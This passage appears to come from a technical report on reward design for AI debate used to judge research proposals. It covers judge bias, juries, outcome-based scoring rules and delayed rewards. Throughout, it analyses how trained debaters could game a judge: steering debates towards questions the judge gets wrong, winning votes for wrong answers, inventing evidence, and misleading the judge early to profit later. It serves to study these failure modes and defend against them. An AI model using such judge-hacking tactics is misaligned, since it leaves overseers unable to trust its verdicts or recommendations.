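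Some of the models' mistakes had nothing to do with research. Swapping the order of the two proposals moved a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. A laboratory can average over both orders, as Baig and colleagues did, but the models most sensitive to order still tended to do worse. The models also favoured whichever proposal better answered the question, although they were instructed to focus on the content of the ideas.

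This second bias affects the comparison that a laboratory cares about most, between two directions for reaching the same goal. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 matched the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If the overall figure of 60% comes from the same runs, it matched them on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, whose proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 points, which is an easy fix if the gain holds up on a larger sample.

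Showing the models examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. Baig and colleagues concluded from the models' written explanations that the models often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A reward model trained on a few experts' preferences could learn the same shortcuts and pass them to the debaters.

### Approving unsound proposals

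Rejecting a badly designed study ought to be easier than matching an expert's taste. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SoundnessBench* on 1,099 proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Each proposal kept the paper's hypothesis and experimental plan but not its results. They labelled each proposal sound or unsound using the reviewers' soundness scores for the full paper, and dropped papers with middling scores or too much disagreement among reviewers.

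Twelve models approved an average of 74.0% of the unsound proposals and 91.8% of the sound ones when simply asked for an assessment. When told to reject any proposal that was not clearly strong, they approved only 19.9% of the unsound proposals, but also only 36.2% of the sound ones. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal under the strict instructions.

Strict instructions barely changed the training signal, which depends on how much more often the judge approves sound proposals than unsound ones. The gap was 17.8 percentage points with the plain instructions and 16.3 with the strict ones. Strictness does make a single approval more informative for a laboratory. If half of all proposals are unsound, an average model's approval raises the probability that a proposal is sound from 50% to about 55% under the plain instructions and about 65% under the strict ones. The strict instructions also make the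 model reject most sound proposals.

The reviewers had seen results that the models had not, so their labels might have been unfair to the models. To check, Ho and colleagues had twelve machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers labeled unsound. An AI system that consulted related papers approved 65.7% of them even at its most balanced setting. The models did notice blatant flaws. When Ho and colleagues changed 100 sound proposals so that their experiments could not test their hypotheses, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

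Ho and colleagues do not claim that soundness predicts impact. A sound study may find nothing of interest, and a flawed one may still lead to productive work. But a judge that misses most design flaws is likely to do even worse at forecasting results, which is harder.

### When a debate improves the verdict

A critic could point out the flaws that such a judge overlooks. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) measured how much an opponent's argument helps. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, and copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for each side. Judges gave their view before and after the debate, and about half began with a mistaken belief.

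Human judges who read a debate improved their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among judges who instead questioned a single adviser arguing for one answer, an arrangement called consultancy. Debate helped, but judges who read one were still wrong on more than two questions in five. The judges' stated confidence helped show which verdicts to trust. In a sample that also included judges from group discussions, 74.0% of verdicts given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were correct, compared with 61.3% of all verdicts.

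AI judges improved less reliably. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be chance. The small open-weight model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a mistaken belief, debate lowered its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%. With a correct belief, its accuracy rose slightly. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected some mistaken beliefs but was still wrong about 80% of the time.

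Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when the judge has to give up a belief. They acknowledge that a judge instructed to take a position may have been following the instruction. If their explanation is right, a laboratory should worry about judges with strong opinions on a field, because a debate might harden those opinions.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found two conditions that predicted when debate helped AI judges on programming problems and logic puzzles. The critic had to classify answers more accurately than the judge, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of accepting them on trust. In the three of five debater-judge pairings that met both conditions, debate raised the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct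 and incorrect answers, by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy. The gain came largely from rejecting wrong answers, the task at which judges of research proposals were weakest.

The other two pairings met neither condition, and debate made no difference. When the judge gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had checked the argument in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It apparently relied on the critic's reasoning instead of its own. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings can support a hypothesis but not establish a law, and that they have not tested the hypothesis on tasks without checkable answers.

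Research directions make both conditions harder to meet. The more capable of two models may not be the better critic. With the plain instructions on Ho and colleagues' proposals, Claude Opus 4.6 had a macro-F1 of 60.2%, while the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 65.2%. Opus as critic would therefore have had no advantage to pass on to Sonnet as judge.

Checking is the harder condition, because a judge cannot run an 18-month project the way it can run a program on a counterexample. In the recorded discussions behind TASTE, about 32% of the disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, found its text confusing or did not know of earlier work. A critic could settle these by quoting a passage or citing a paper. Another 44% came from different expectations about how a technique would behave, or different weights on importance, tractability and novelty. A quotation cannot settle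 these, so the judge would have to rely on its own opinion or the critic's word.

### Random error and shared error

Averaging votes reduces random error but not shared error, which pushes every vote in the same direction. If q is the probability that a single vote is wrong on a given question, and the votes are independent, the probability that most of nine votes are wrong is the sum, for k from 5 to 9, of

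C(9, k) qᵏ (1 − q)⁹⁻ᵏ

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k votes out of nine. The table gives some illustrative results.

| Probability that one vote is wrong | Majority of three is wrong | Majority of nine is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 22% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 78% | 90% |

Adding votes makes a correct verdict more likely if the judge usually gets the question right, and less likely if it usually gets it wrong. If the judge gives the same wrong answer every time, nine votes are no better than one.

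Debate training usually rewards a debater with its share of the votes. If q, the probability that a judge votes for the wrong answer, is 0.7, a debater defending that answer earns 0.7 on average, however many votes the laboratory collects. Extra votes only make the reward less variable, so the debater needs fewer examples to learn that defending the wrong answer is rewarded.

Juries of different models can have the same problem. Nine of the twelve models that Ho and colleagues tested each approved more than 70% of the unsound proposals. If these nine voted as a jury and their errors were independent, the majority would approve more than 90% of unsound proposals. Even if their errors were distributed in the way that produced the fewest wrong verdicts, the majority would approve at least 46%.

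### Why training finds the questions the judge gets wrong

A laboratory that tests its judge on a random sample of questions may never notice that taking more votes makes the judge less accurate on some of them. Suppose, again for illustration, that the judge is wrong with probability 0.3 on 80% of questions and with probability 0.7 on the other 20%. Across all questions, a single vote is wrong 38% of the time and a majority of nine is wrong 26% of the time. The overall error falls even though the majority vote raises it from 70% to 90% on a fifth of the questions.

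The mixture of questions changes once the debaters train, because a debater has some control over what a debate is about. It can recommend one kind of direction over another, or steer the argument towards a comparison that the judge handles badly, such as novelty when the real difficulty is cost. Most of these moves begin as accidental variations between samples. On a question that the judge usually gets wrong, a bad recommendation is rewarded more often than a good one, so training favours the bad one. If harmful questions come to make up 60% of debates, a single vote is wrong 54% of the time and a majority vote of nine is wrong 58% of the time. The judge has not changed, and was more accurate at first because harmful questions were rare.

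Differences in skill between the two sides can have a similar effect. Legal Futures, in *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, reported on simulated trials in which the stronger AI advocate won between 58% and 71% of cases on average before 20 AI judges. In the most uneven contests it won 90%. Human judges may be vulnerable as well. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines whether rhetorical strategies give one side an advantage when the correct answer is known, and concludes that cognitive biases do compromise debate. Even between evenly matched copies of one model, the research direction that is easier to defend eloquently may beat the one more likely to work.

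### What a jury can repair

Different judges may make different mistakes. Suppose that each of three models errs on a fixed 20% of questions. If they are copies of one model, a majority vote also errs on 20%. If they are different models that err independently, the majority errs on only 10.4%, because at least two of them have to fail on the same question. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that juries could reduce judge hacking in this way. Citing Carro and colleagues, who tested the idea, they also warn that a jury with shared biases would keep the majority's error.

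After a debate, Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of human judges by voting in small groups, and accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. When confident voters got more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy.

Panels of AI judges did much worse. In three-member panels of Claude Sonnet 4, requiring consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, and expanding panels from three members to seven made no significant difference. The judges tended to conform to the majority. In seven-member panels, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 16.5% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time.

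Panels that mixed models from several companies reversed this pattern, with 11.1% abandoning a correct answer and 27.8% correcting a wrong one. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. But Carro and colleagues also gave the mixed judges different demographic personas, so they cannot attribute the benefit to mixing models alone. They did not test simple voting with mixed panels, the arrangement a training run would most naturally use.

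In these experiments the debaters argued for fixed statements and did not train against the jury. For Voudouris and colleagues, the crucial test is the worst claim that a debater could reach. In the example with three different judges, training would push the debaters towards the 10.4% of questions on which at least two judges fail. A jury therefore makes exploitable questions harder to find, but a debater that finds one gets the same reward as it would from a single judge.

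A laboratory can test its critic on old proposals, and it could use the same proposals to find where each candidate judge goes wrong. It could then choose judges that fail on different proposals, which is more informative than choosing them by manufacturer. The old proposals would not contain the arguments that debaters invent during training, so the laboratory would have to repeat the check on debates from later in the run.

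## Turning an eventual outcome into a reward for a debater

A laboratory that distrusts its judge could wait and reward its debaters based on how the research turns out. A debater cannot make an experiment succeed by arguing persuasively, but a research direction can fail after a good argument for it or succeed after a bad one. The laboratory therefore needs a rule that connects the outcome to something the debater did, which the most obvious rule fails to do.

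### When the reward does not depend on the speech

Suppose the laboratory assigns sides, as Arnesen and colleagues did in their debates about short stories. One debater must argue that a direction will meet its success criterion, and the other that it will not. The laboratory pursues the direction regardless. After 18 months, it gives a reward of 1 to the debater whose side proved right and 0 to the other.

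If the direction succeeds with probability p, the debater arguing for success earns p on average, whatever speech it gives. Averaging the policy gradient over all its possible speeches gives

E[Δθ] = α (p − b) Σ πθ(a | s) ∇ log πθ(a | s)

The factor p − b is the same for every speech a, so it comes out of the sum. Since ∇ log π = ∇π / π, each term in the sum reduces to ∇πθ(a | s). The sum is therefore the gradient of the total probability of all speeches. That total is always 1, so its gradient and the expected update are both zero.

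Each individual update is nonzero. With p and b both at 0.2, a success gives the speech a score of +0.8 and a failure gives it −0.2. Training makes whatever the debater happened to say more likely one time in five, and slightly less likely four times in five. These changes cancel on average, so more outcomes would only add noise.

Comparing several speeches at once removes the noise but leaves the debater nothing to learn from. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trains a forecasting model by sampling four responses to each question and subtracting the group's average reward from each response's reward. Four speeches for the same assigned side would all earn the same reward, so every difference would be zero. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), which trains a model on questions with known answers, drops questions on which all the sampled responses earn the same reward.

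The speech does affect the reward if the laboratory funds the direction only when the judge favours it, but this gives the opposing debater a perverse incentive. That debater earns 1 only if the laboratory funds the direction and it fails. Suppose a direction has a 20% chance of success and a sound objection would cut its chance of funding from 60% to 30%. The objection would also cut the opponent's expected reward from 0.48 to 0.24, so training would teach the opponent to argue weakly against bad directions.

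Oesterheld and Conitzer reach a general version of this conclusion in *Decision Scoring Rules*. They ask how a decision-maker should reward experts whose recommendations it will follow, when it can observe only the result of the action it takes. Their theorems imply that no expert may benefit from the project's failure. A zero-sum reward based on success, with r for one debater and 1 − r for the other, breaks this rule.

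### Paying for the choice of proposal

The gradient is no longer zero if the debater chooses which direction to recommend, because different responses then lead to different results. *Learning from Self-Debate* uses this kind of reward, giving its model +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. For decisions, Oesterheld and Conitzer show that an expert with a fixed share in the project's value does best by recommending the most valuable action. *Eliciting predictions and recommendations for decision making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) also shows that, for a broad class of preferences, a decision-maker can get a single expert to recommend the action the decision-maker prefers.

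This reward teaches a model which directions tend to work, but not how to argue. If the laboratory follows the recommendation without weighing the accompanying speech, two speeches for the same direction have the same expected reward, so the zero-gradient argument applies again.

Rewarding a debater for the value of the result would discourage it from gaming the criterion with safe, dull directions, but someone would have to measure that value. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that if the laboratory also rewards accurate forecasts, it favours actions with predictable results over good ones. For example, suppose the penalty is the squared error of the forecast. An honest forecast for a direction with a 50% chance of success receives an average penalty of 0.25, while one for a direction with a 1% chance receives about 0.01, so the debater does better by recommending the direction that will almost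 certainly fail.

They also show how to get an honest estimate without this side effect. In the simplest form of their rule, the debater recommends a direction, states its expected value m, and later earns

m × y − m²/2

where y is the value that the direction turned out to have. The debater in effect buys m shares in the project at a price that rises as it buys, so it gains by stopping when the price reaches what it believes a share is worth. If the true expected value is v, the best statement is m = v, which earns v²/2 on average. The direction with a 50% chance then earns 0.125 and the hopeless one almost nothing. The debater cannot earn more by being accurate about anything else, such as the spread of possible results, because Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any such reward would distort the recommendation.

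### Paying for the result of the adopted direction

To make the arguing matter, the laboratory can let the debate settle which direction it adopts and then give both debaters the result as their reward. Suppose two directions succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and a speech leads the laboratory to adopt direction 1 with probability q. The expected reward is

p₂ + q (p₁ − p₂)

A debater gets a higher reward for a speech that raises q when direction 1 is better or lowers q when it is worse. The rule therefore trains debaters to steer the laboratory towards better directions.

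The reward gives only a weak signal about the effect of a speech. If the directions have success rates of 30% and 20%, a speech that raises q from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the expected reward from 0.25 to 0.26. The reward itself is 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.43. The number of outcomes needed to detect so small a difference depends on the reward variance, which the next section covers.

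The rule also rewards persuasion by any means, so a debater that invents evidence for the better direction is rewarded as much as one that finds real evidence. Because both debaters receive the same reward, neither gains by defeating the other. If both favour the same direction, for good or bad reasons, their only incentive to look for its flaws is the chance that the other direction would do better.

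A common reward also doesn't distinguish a debater who changed the outcome from one who merely took part. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that experts whose information proves worthless still receive a positive expected payment under schemes like this. In training, a baseline removes the constant part of that reward, so an idle debater doesn't learn to be idle. But each debater's speeches still add noise to the other's updates.

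### Paying for a better forecast

The laboratory can also reward a debater for making the judge's forecast more accurate. Before and after each speech, the judge states a probability that the research direction will succeed, and the laboratory later compares both probabilities with the outcome. This requires a scoring rule, which turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if any other report gives a lower expected score.

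The Brier score is a common strictly proper rule. For a forecast p and an outcome y of 0 or 1, its negative form is −(p − y)². If the true chance is q, the expected score is

−(p − q)² − q(1 − q)

The second term does not depend on the forecast, so the score is highest at p = q. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one lacks this property. For a direction with a 20% chance of success, a model that always answered "failure" would earn 0.8 on average, while one that answered "success" a fifth of the time would earn 0.68. *SanSi* (2026), which trains a model to choose among options, makes the same point and subtracts the probability the model assigned to its answer from the reward. In all three runs, the model had a lower expected calibration error (the average gap between its stated confidence and how often it is right) than under ordinary supervised training.

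A speech that moves the judge from p₀ to p₁ then earns the improvement in the score:

(p₀ − y)² − (p₁ − y)²

Suppose a research direction has a 20% chance of success, and an objection moves the judge's forecast from 0.5 to 0.3. The objection earns 0.16 if the direction fails and loses 0.24 if it succeeds, for an average gain of 0.08. An objection that moved the forecast from 0.2 to 0.05 would lose on average, even though the direction usually fails. This rule trains debaters to make the judge's forecast more accurate, including by conceding a good point. It is compatible with debate because a critic gains nothing on average by attacking a direction that the judge already assesses correctly.

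Two recent training schemes reward changes, one in a listener's belief and the other in the correctness of an answer. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) rewards a persuader for the change in a frozen listener's belief, because rewarding the level of belief would credit the persuader for agreement it did not produce. But this scheme rewards movement towards acceptance whether or not acceptance is justified. *Beyond Solo and Consistency* (2026) trains a system to decide which messages the agents in a debate should exchange. A message that turns a wrong answer into a right one earns a bonus, and one that does the reverse receives an equal penalty. This scheme needs known answers, which a laboratory has only after the research is over.

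Rewarding forecasts also lets a laboratory use one project's result to score several speeches. It could sample multiple versions of a speech from the same point in a debate, as Kenton and colleagues do, and store the judge's forecast after each one. Suppose four versions of an objection leave the judge at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and the research direction fails. Their scores relative to the group average are about +0.17, +0.14, +0.02 and −0.32. One project is enough because its result doesn't depend on which forecast the laboratory scores. A single failure gives the forecast of 0.1 the highest score even if the true chance of success was 0.2, so the scores favour the most accurate forecast only on average over many projects.

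A debater can exploit a judge whose starting forecast is systematically wrong. If the judge starts at 0.5 for every proposal and only 20% succeed, a debater who always talks the judge down to 0.2 earns 0.09 on average without saying anything about the proposal. The laboratory can prevent this by starting the judge at the historical success rate. It is harder to stop a debater with several turns from misleading the other participants early and profiting from the correction later. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues acknowledge that this weakness exists even in ordinary prediction markets, where each expert's reward is the change in score from updating a shared forecast.

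### A critic that could classify but not convince

No published experiment appears to have trained debaters on how real research turned out. Turtel and colleagues train a model on real events, but it forecasts without an opponent or a judge.

The closest experiment is a side study by Kenton and colleagues. Bob's reward in their mathematics debates had stopped rising early, so they tested whether Bob could do better by keeping Alice fixed as Gemini 2.5 Flash and training only Bob, using the answer key. In one version, Bob assessed each of Alice's solutions and was rewarded for matching the key. In the other, Bob was rewarded when the frozen judge reached the correct verdict, so it had to defend Alice's solution when it was right and refute it when it was wrong. In the main experiments, Bob's reward always favored attacking.

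Bob learned to classify solutions reasonably well, including solutions to problems it had not trained on, but was much slower at learning to convince the judge of the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may be too noisy to give a clear signal, or too unlikely to change its first assessment. They also caution that the rewards in the two versions are not directly comparable.

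Collecting more votes per debate would help if the judge is noisy, but a stubborn judge would require a different remedy because its verdict hardly changes with the critique. The reward then hardly depends on what Bob writes, and the expected update shrinks towards zero, as it does with assigned sides. A laboratory could tell the two cases apart with a small experiment that samples several critiques of one solution, collects many votes on each and checks whether the average vote differs between critiques.

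The result weakens the case for rewarding debaters who improve a judge's forecast. Bob had many correct answers available immediately and still made slow progress, whereas research outcomes would be later, fewer and noisier. The result is more favourable to training a model to assess directions itself, since Bob's difficulty was in the step that went through the judge. But the result comes from one kind of problem and one pair of models, and it might differ with a judge that accepted correction more readily.

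### The result the laboratory never sees

Every rule that depends on the outcome has to deal with the counterfactual outcome, meaning what the rejected direction would have achieved. Leaving it out of the reward gives debaters a reason to manipulate the choice. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a manager who will hire developer A or developer B, whichever has the better forecast of finishing on time. The current forecasts are 60% for A and 80% for B, but an expert believes A's should be 70%. If the expert reports honestly, the manager hires B, and the expert earns nothing because B's forecast was already right. If the expert instead pushes B's forecast below 70%, the manager hires A, and the expert earns a reward for correcting A's forecast, while the false forecast for B is never scored because B wasn't hired.

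A debater could treat a rejected research direction in the same way. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) points out that a predictor rewarded for accuracy also has an incentive to steer the decision-maker towards predictable actions, and proposes scoring several predictors against each other in a zero-sum game. If two debaters with the same information forecast the adopted direction, and each earns its own score minus the other's, neither can expect to gain from the laboratory choosing one direction over the other, or from failure itself. This removes a reason to manipulate the choice, but the laboratory still doesn't learn how the rejected direction would have turned out.

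To learn that, the laboratory has to fund the rejected direction occasionally, at random and with a known probability. It can then use inverse-probability weighting to correct for how rarely it does so. If d was the probability of funding a direction, the laboratory records y/d when it funds the direction and 0 when it does not. A direction funded one time in ten counts ten times as much when it is funded, so the records are correct on average.

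Chen and colleagues apply this correction to forecasts by dividing each score by the probability of the action taken. With the Brier score, the expert in the hiring example would then gain 0.01 on average by honestly correcting A's forecast, whichever developer the manager hired. Lowering B's forecast to 65% would reduce the expert's average score by 0.0225, more than that gain. They also prove that the decision-maker must give every action some chance of being chosen. If the laboratory always funds the judge's favourite, no rule of this kind can make honest forecasts the best policy.

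The price of the correction is variance. Take a direction with a 20% success rate that the laboratory would fund one time in ten. The record is 10 with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 0.2, as it should be, and its variance is

0.02 × 10² − 0.2² = 1.96

If the laboratory observed every result, the variance would be 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, about a twelfth as much. For the preferred direction, which it funds nine times in ten, the variance is 0.18. The variance is high mainly for the rejected directions, which the laboratory knows least about.

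With 40 choices a year, the laboratory would fund about four rejected directions, and on average fewer than one would succeed. The estimated success rate would be 0% in about 45% of years, 25% in a year with one success and 50% in a year with two. Capping the weight at 5 would cut the variance to 0.49 but also halve the estimated success rate, so debaters would learn to underrate rejected directions. Chen and colleagues show that the worst-case payment grows without limit as the probability of an action approaches zero. They also doubt that a manager would hire the slower developer just to keep the forecasts honest. A laboratory might be more willing to fund an unpopular direction, since it can produce a surprising result.

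### Biases that weighting does not remove

Weighting corrects only for which directions the laboratory funds, and the recorded outcomes can be biased in other ways. If the laboratory gives its favourite directions more staff and computing time, they succeed more often, and the debaters who recommended them earn credit for the extra resources. If graders know how a project ended when they assess whether its plan was sound, their grades reflect luck as well as soundness. If failures go unrecorded, debaters who recommended fragile directions get too much credit.

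Unequal resources are the hardest of these to detect, because the forecasts look accurate. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that somehow makes itself come true. A prediction can also defeat itself. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* describes how a seemingly accurate prediction that a pneumonia patient is at low risk can mislead decisions about care. A laboratory could set each project's budget before the debate, or at least record it, so that it can compare directions that received similar support.

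Turtel and colleagues partly safeguard grading by having a separate frozen model decide whether each event happened. This model has later news that the forecaster lacked, but it never sees the forecasts, so its mistakes add noise that the forecaster cannot learn to exploit through its answers. A laboratory could likewise keep the debate transcript from whoever checks the success criterion. These graders must know how the project ended, so the laboratory should ask them whether the project met the criterion it wrote beforehand, not whether the idea was good.

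### Rewards that arrive after the model has changed

Ordinary reinforcement learning software needs a reward as soon as the model finishes its response. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) modifies such software to wait for real events. At 20:00 each day, the system gives a model 500 yes-or-no questions whose answers should become known the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a two-degree band. The model attempts each question four times, and in each attempt it must search the web at least once before stating a probability.

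The system saves each attempt as a trajectory, a record of the question, the time, the searches, what they returned and the forecast. At 20:30 the next day it looks up the outcomes, adds them to the trajectories and computes the negative Brier score for each forecast. An attempt that never stated a valid probability gets −1, the worst possible score. The system then trains the model on the completed trajectories, using the text that the model wrote, including its search queries, but not the search results.

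Han and colleagues trained three small open-weight models this way for eight days and tested each day's version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy generally improved, and the probabilities became better calibrated. This shows that a model can learn from a reward that arrives a day later. It offers less support for training on research outcomes, because the questions were plentiful, the wait was short and the forecasts had no effect on the events.

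Even with a one-day wait, the system could not retrieve an answer for about 36% of the questions on average over five days, and it discarded them. Han and colleagues acknowledge that this wastes useful data and leave longer delays to future work. Research projects often run late because they are failing, so discarding late answers would also inflate the success rate. For example, if 20 of 100 projects succeeded and 35 of the failures missed the deadline for checking, discarding those 35 would raise the apparent success rate from 20% to 31%.

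The model also changes while its reward is pending. FutureWorld's timetable implies that a model goes through about one update between making a forecast and learning from it. Han and colleagues describe no correction for this, but the effect is probably small after one day. After 18 months, the laboratory may have a different model altogether, one that would never have given the speech being rewarded.

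The standard correction, which resembles inverse-probability weighting, multiplies the reward by the probability that the current model would give the speech, divided by the probability that the old model would give it. For long speeches this ratio becomes extreme. If the current model makes each of 300 tokens 2% less likely than the old one did, the ratio is about 0.002, and the outcome hardly counts. If it makes each token 2% more likely, the ratio is about 380, and a single project can dominate the update.

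A forecast of the success rate is easier to reuse than a speech, because the laboratory can ask the current model the same question, using only information from before the debate, and score the new answer against the old outcome. To be able to reuse both, the laboratory has to store the transcript, the material the debaters had, the old model's probability for each token, the judge's forecast before and after each speech, the criterion as written, and the probability it gave each direction of being funded. It cannot reliably reconstruct the funding probabilities later, and without them it cannot correct for the directions it rejected.

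## Discounting and reward variance when outcomes take months or years

Research outcomes take a long time to arrive, and luck also affects every one of them. The number of outcomes a laboratory needs therefore depends on reward variance, which is how much the reward for the same behaviour varies by chance.

### How many outcomes a comparison needs

Suppose the laboratory has two versions of its debater, policies X and Y. It follows X's recommendation on a random half of its choices and Y's on the other half. Directions that X recommends succeed 30% of the time, and those that Y recommends succeed 20% of the time. A reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.21 for X and 0.16 for Y. After n outcomes for each policy, the difference between the two observed success rates has a standard deviation of

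√(0.37/n)

A full year of choices gives 20 outcomes each for X and Y. The standard deviation of the estimated difference is then 0.136, which is larger than the true difference of 0.10, and Y would match or beat X in 29% of such comparisons. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.05, half the true difference, takes 148 outcomes each. The laboratory would need 7.4 years to make those 296 choices and another 18 months to learn the last results.

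Measuring smaller differences takes far more outcomes, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference. In the earlier example, a more persuasive speech raised the expected reward from 0.25 to 0.26. Measuring that difference with the same relative precision would take about 15,200 outcomes for each version of the speech, or 760 years of choices. A debater can learn from outcomes which broad kinds of direction tend to work, but hardly anything about which speech to give.

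Comparing forecasts takes fewer projects, because the laboratory can score two forecasts on the same project, so chance in the outcome affects both scores. Suppose a model forecasts a 0.3 chance of success for directions whose true chance is 0.2. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 0.2 would do better by 0.01 on average, and the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.08 per project. Reaching the same relative precision then takes 256 projects, or 6.4 years of choices.

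The policy gradient takes a small step after each outcome, before the result is statistically clear, and steps in the wrong direction partly cancel. A language model also uses the same parameters for every question, so a result in one field may improve its recommendations in another. The figures above are therefore a rough guide rather than a strict requirement, but a training run that ends after 20 outcomes for each policy can easily strengthen the worse habit.

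### When outcomes beat a biased judge

Verdicts can be biased, and collecting more of them does not remove the bias. Suppose the laboratory collects so many verdicts that their random error disappears, but the judge's estimate of the difference between X and Y is still off by 0.08. The estimate's mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance, is then 0.08² = 0.0064. For unbiased outcomes, the mean squared error is 0.37/n, which falls below 0.0064 once n reaches 58. The laboratory would need 2.9 years of choices to collect 58 outcomes for each policy, plus the 18-month wait.

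| Judge's bias | Outcomes for each policy to match the judge | Years of choices | Years until the last result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 925 | 46.3 | 47.8 |
| 0.04 | 232 | 11.6 | 13.1 |
| 0.08 | 58 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| 0.12 | 26 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 0.16 | 15 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

The mean squared error measures how well the laboratory knows the size of the difference between the policies, but the laboratory may only need to know which policy is better. If the judge's bias favours Y by 0.08, the judge still puts X ahead by 0.02, so unlimited verdicts would pick X every time, while 58 outcomes per policy would pick X only about 89% of the time. If the bias is 0.12, unlimited verdicts would pick Y every time, and even 20 outcomes per policy would do better. Unlimited verdicts therefore pick the better policy as long as the bias is smaller than the true difference between the policies, but the laboratory knows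 neither number.

Assuming a fixed bias also makes verdicts look better than they are. Training rewards whatever raises the judge's score, and in the experiments of Kenton and colleagues the single-player baseline gradually learned to win votes for wrong answers. If the bias grew from 0.02 to 0.12 during training, the break-even point would fall from 925 outcomes to 26, and at some point the judge would start to prefer the wrong policy. The laboratory would still be collecting 40 outcomes a year, each about a model from 18 months earlier. An opponent slowed this drift in the mathematics experiments, so how fast the bias grows depends on the debate rules as well as the amount of training.

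The calculation also ignores the biases that abandoned projects and rejected directions introduce into outcomes.

### What discounting does to a slow reward

If all results take equally long to arrive, discounting has the same effect as reducing the step size α and makes no difference to what the model can learn. With γ at 0.99 a month and every result arriving after 18 months, the average rewards for X and Y fall from 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.25 and 0.17. The difference between them shrinks from 0.10 to 0.083, but its standard deviation with 20 outcomes each shrinks in the same proportion, from 0.136 to 0.114, so the laboratory still needs 148 outcomes.

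Discounting does change what the model learns when rewards come at different times. Suppose one direction has a 40% chance of success after 6 months and another has a 50% chance after 24 months. Their discounted values are equal when

0.4 γ⁶ = 0.5 γ²⁴

which gives γ¹⁸ = 0.8, or a monthly γ of about 0.988. At 0.99 the slower direction has the higher value, 0.393 against 0.377. At 0.98 the quicker one wins, 0.354 against 0.308. A developer who lowered γ slightly to make training more stable would also be teaching the debaters to recommend short projects.

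A laboratory may have good reasons to want quick results, since a team that finishes in 6 months can start another project. Four such projects in a row would produce 1.6 successes on average in the time the longer project takes to produce 0.5. But if that is the reason, the laboratory should subtract a penalty from each project's reward for the time and staff it uses, because a γ chosen for other purposes will match the value of that time only by chance.

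The discount factor's unit of time matters as much as its value. Training software normally counts time in model steps, such as tokens or turns, and no model steps pass while the laboratory waits for a result. A discount factor of 0.99 per token would multiply the reward for the first token of a 3,000-token debate by less than one ten-trillionth, while an 18-month wait would have no effect. Debaters would learn to be brief instead of recommending quick projects. A laboratory that wants to discount by the month can keep the usual setting of 1 for model steps and multiply each outcome by γᵈ, where γ is the monthly discount factor and d is the number of months the project took.

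### Why a shorter horizon can help

A low γ can still improve learning when an agent makes many decisions in a row. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explained why. They considered an agent that estimates from data how its surroundings respond to each action and then plans using that estimate. The real objective has a discount factor γeval, but the agent can plan with a smaller γ. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent loses no more than

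(γeval − γ) Rmax / ((1 − γeval)(1 − γ)) + (2 Rmax / (1 − γ)²) √(log(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / 2n)

Here Rmax is the largest possible reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of situations and actions, and n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each situation. |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at the chosen γ.

The term before the plus sign is the bias from ignoring distant rewards, and it falls to zero as γ rises to γeval. The term after it covers errors in the data. It grows with γ, partly because more policies could be best when the horizon is longer. At γ = 0, only the policy that always takes the highest immediate reward can be best. Near γ = 1, at least |A| to the power |S| − 2 policies can be. In a problem with ten situations and two actions, that is 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. With more candidates, a bad policy is more likely to look good by luck.

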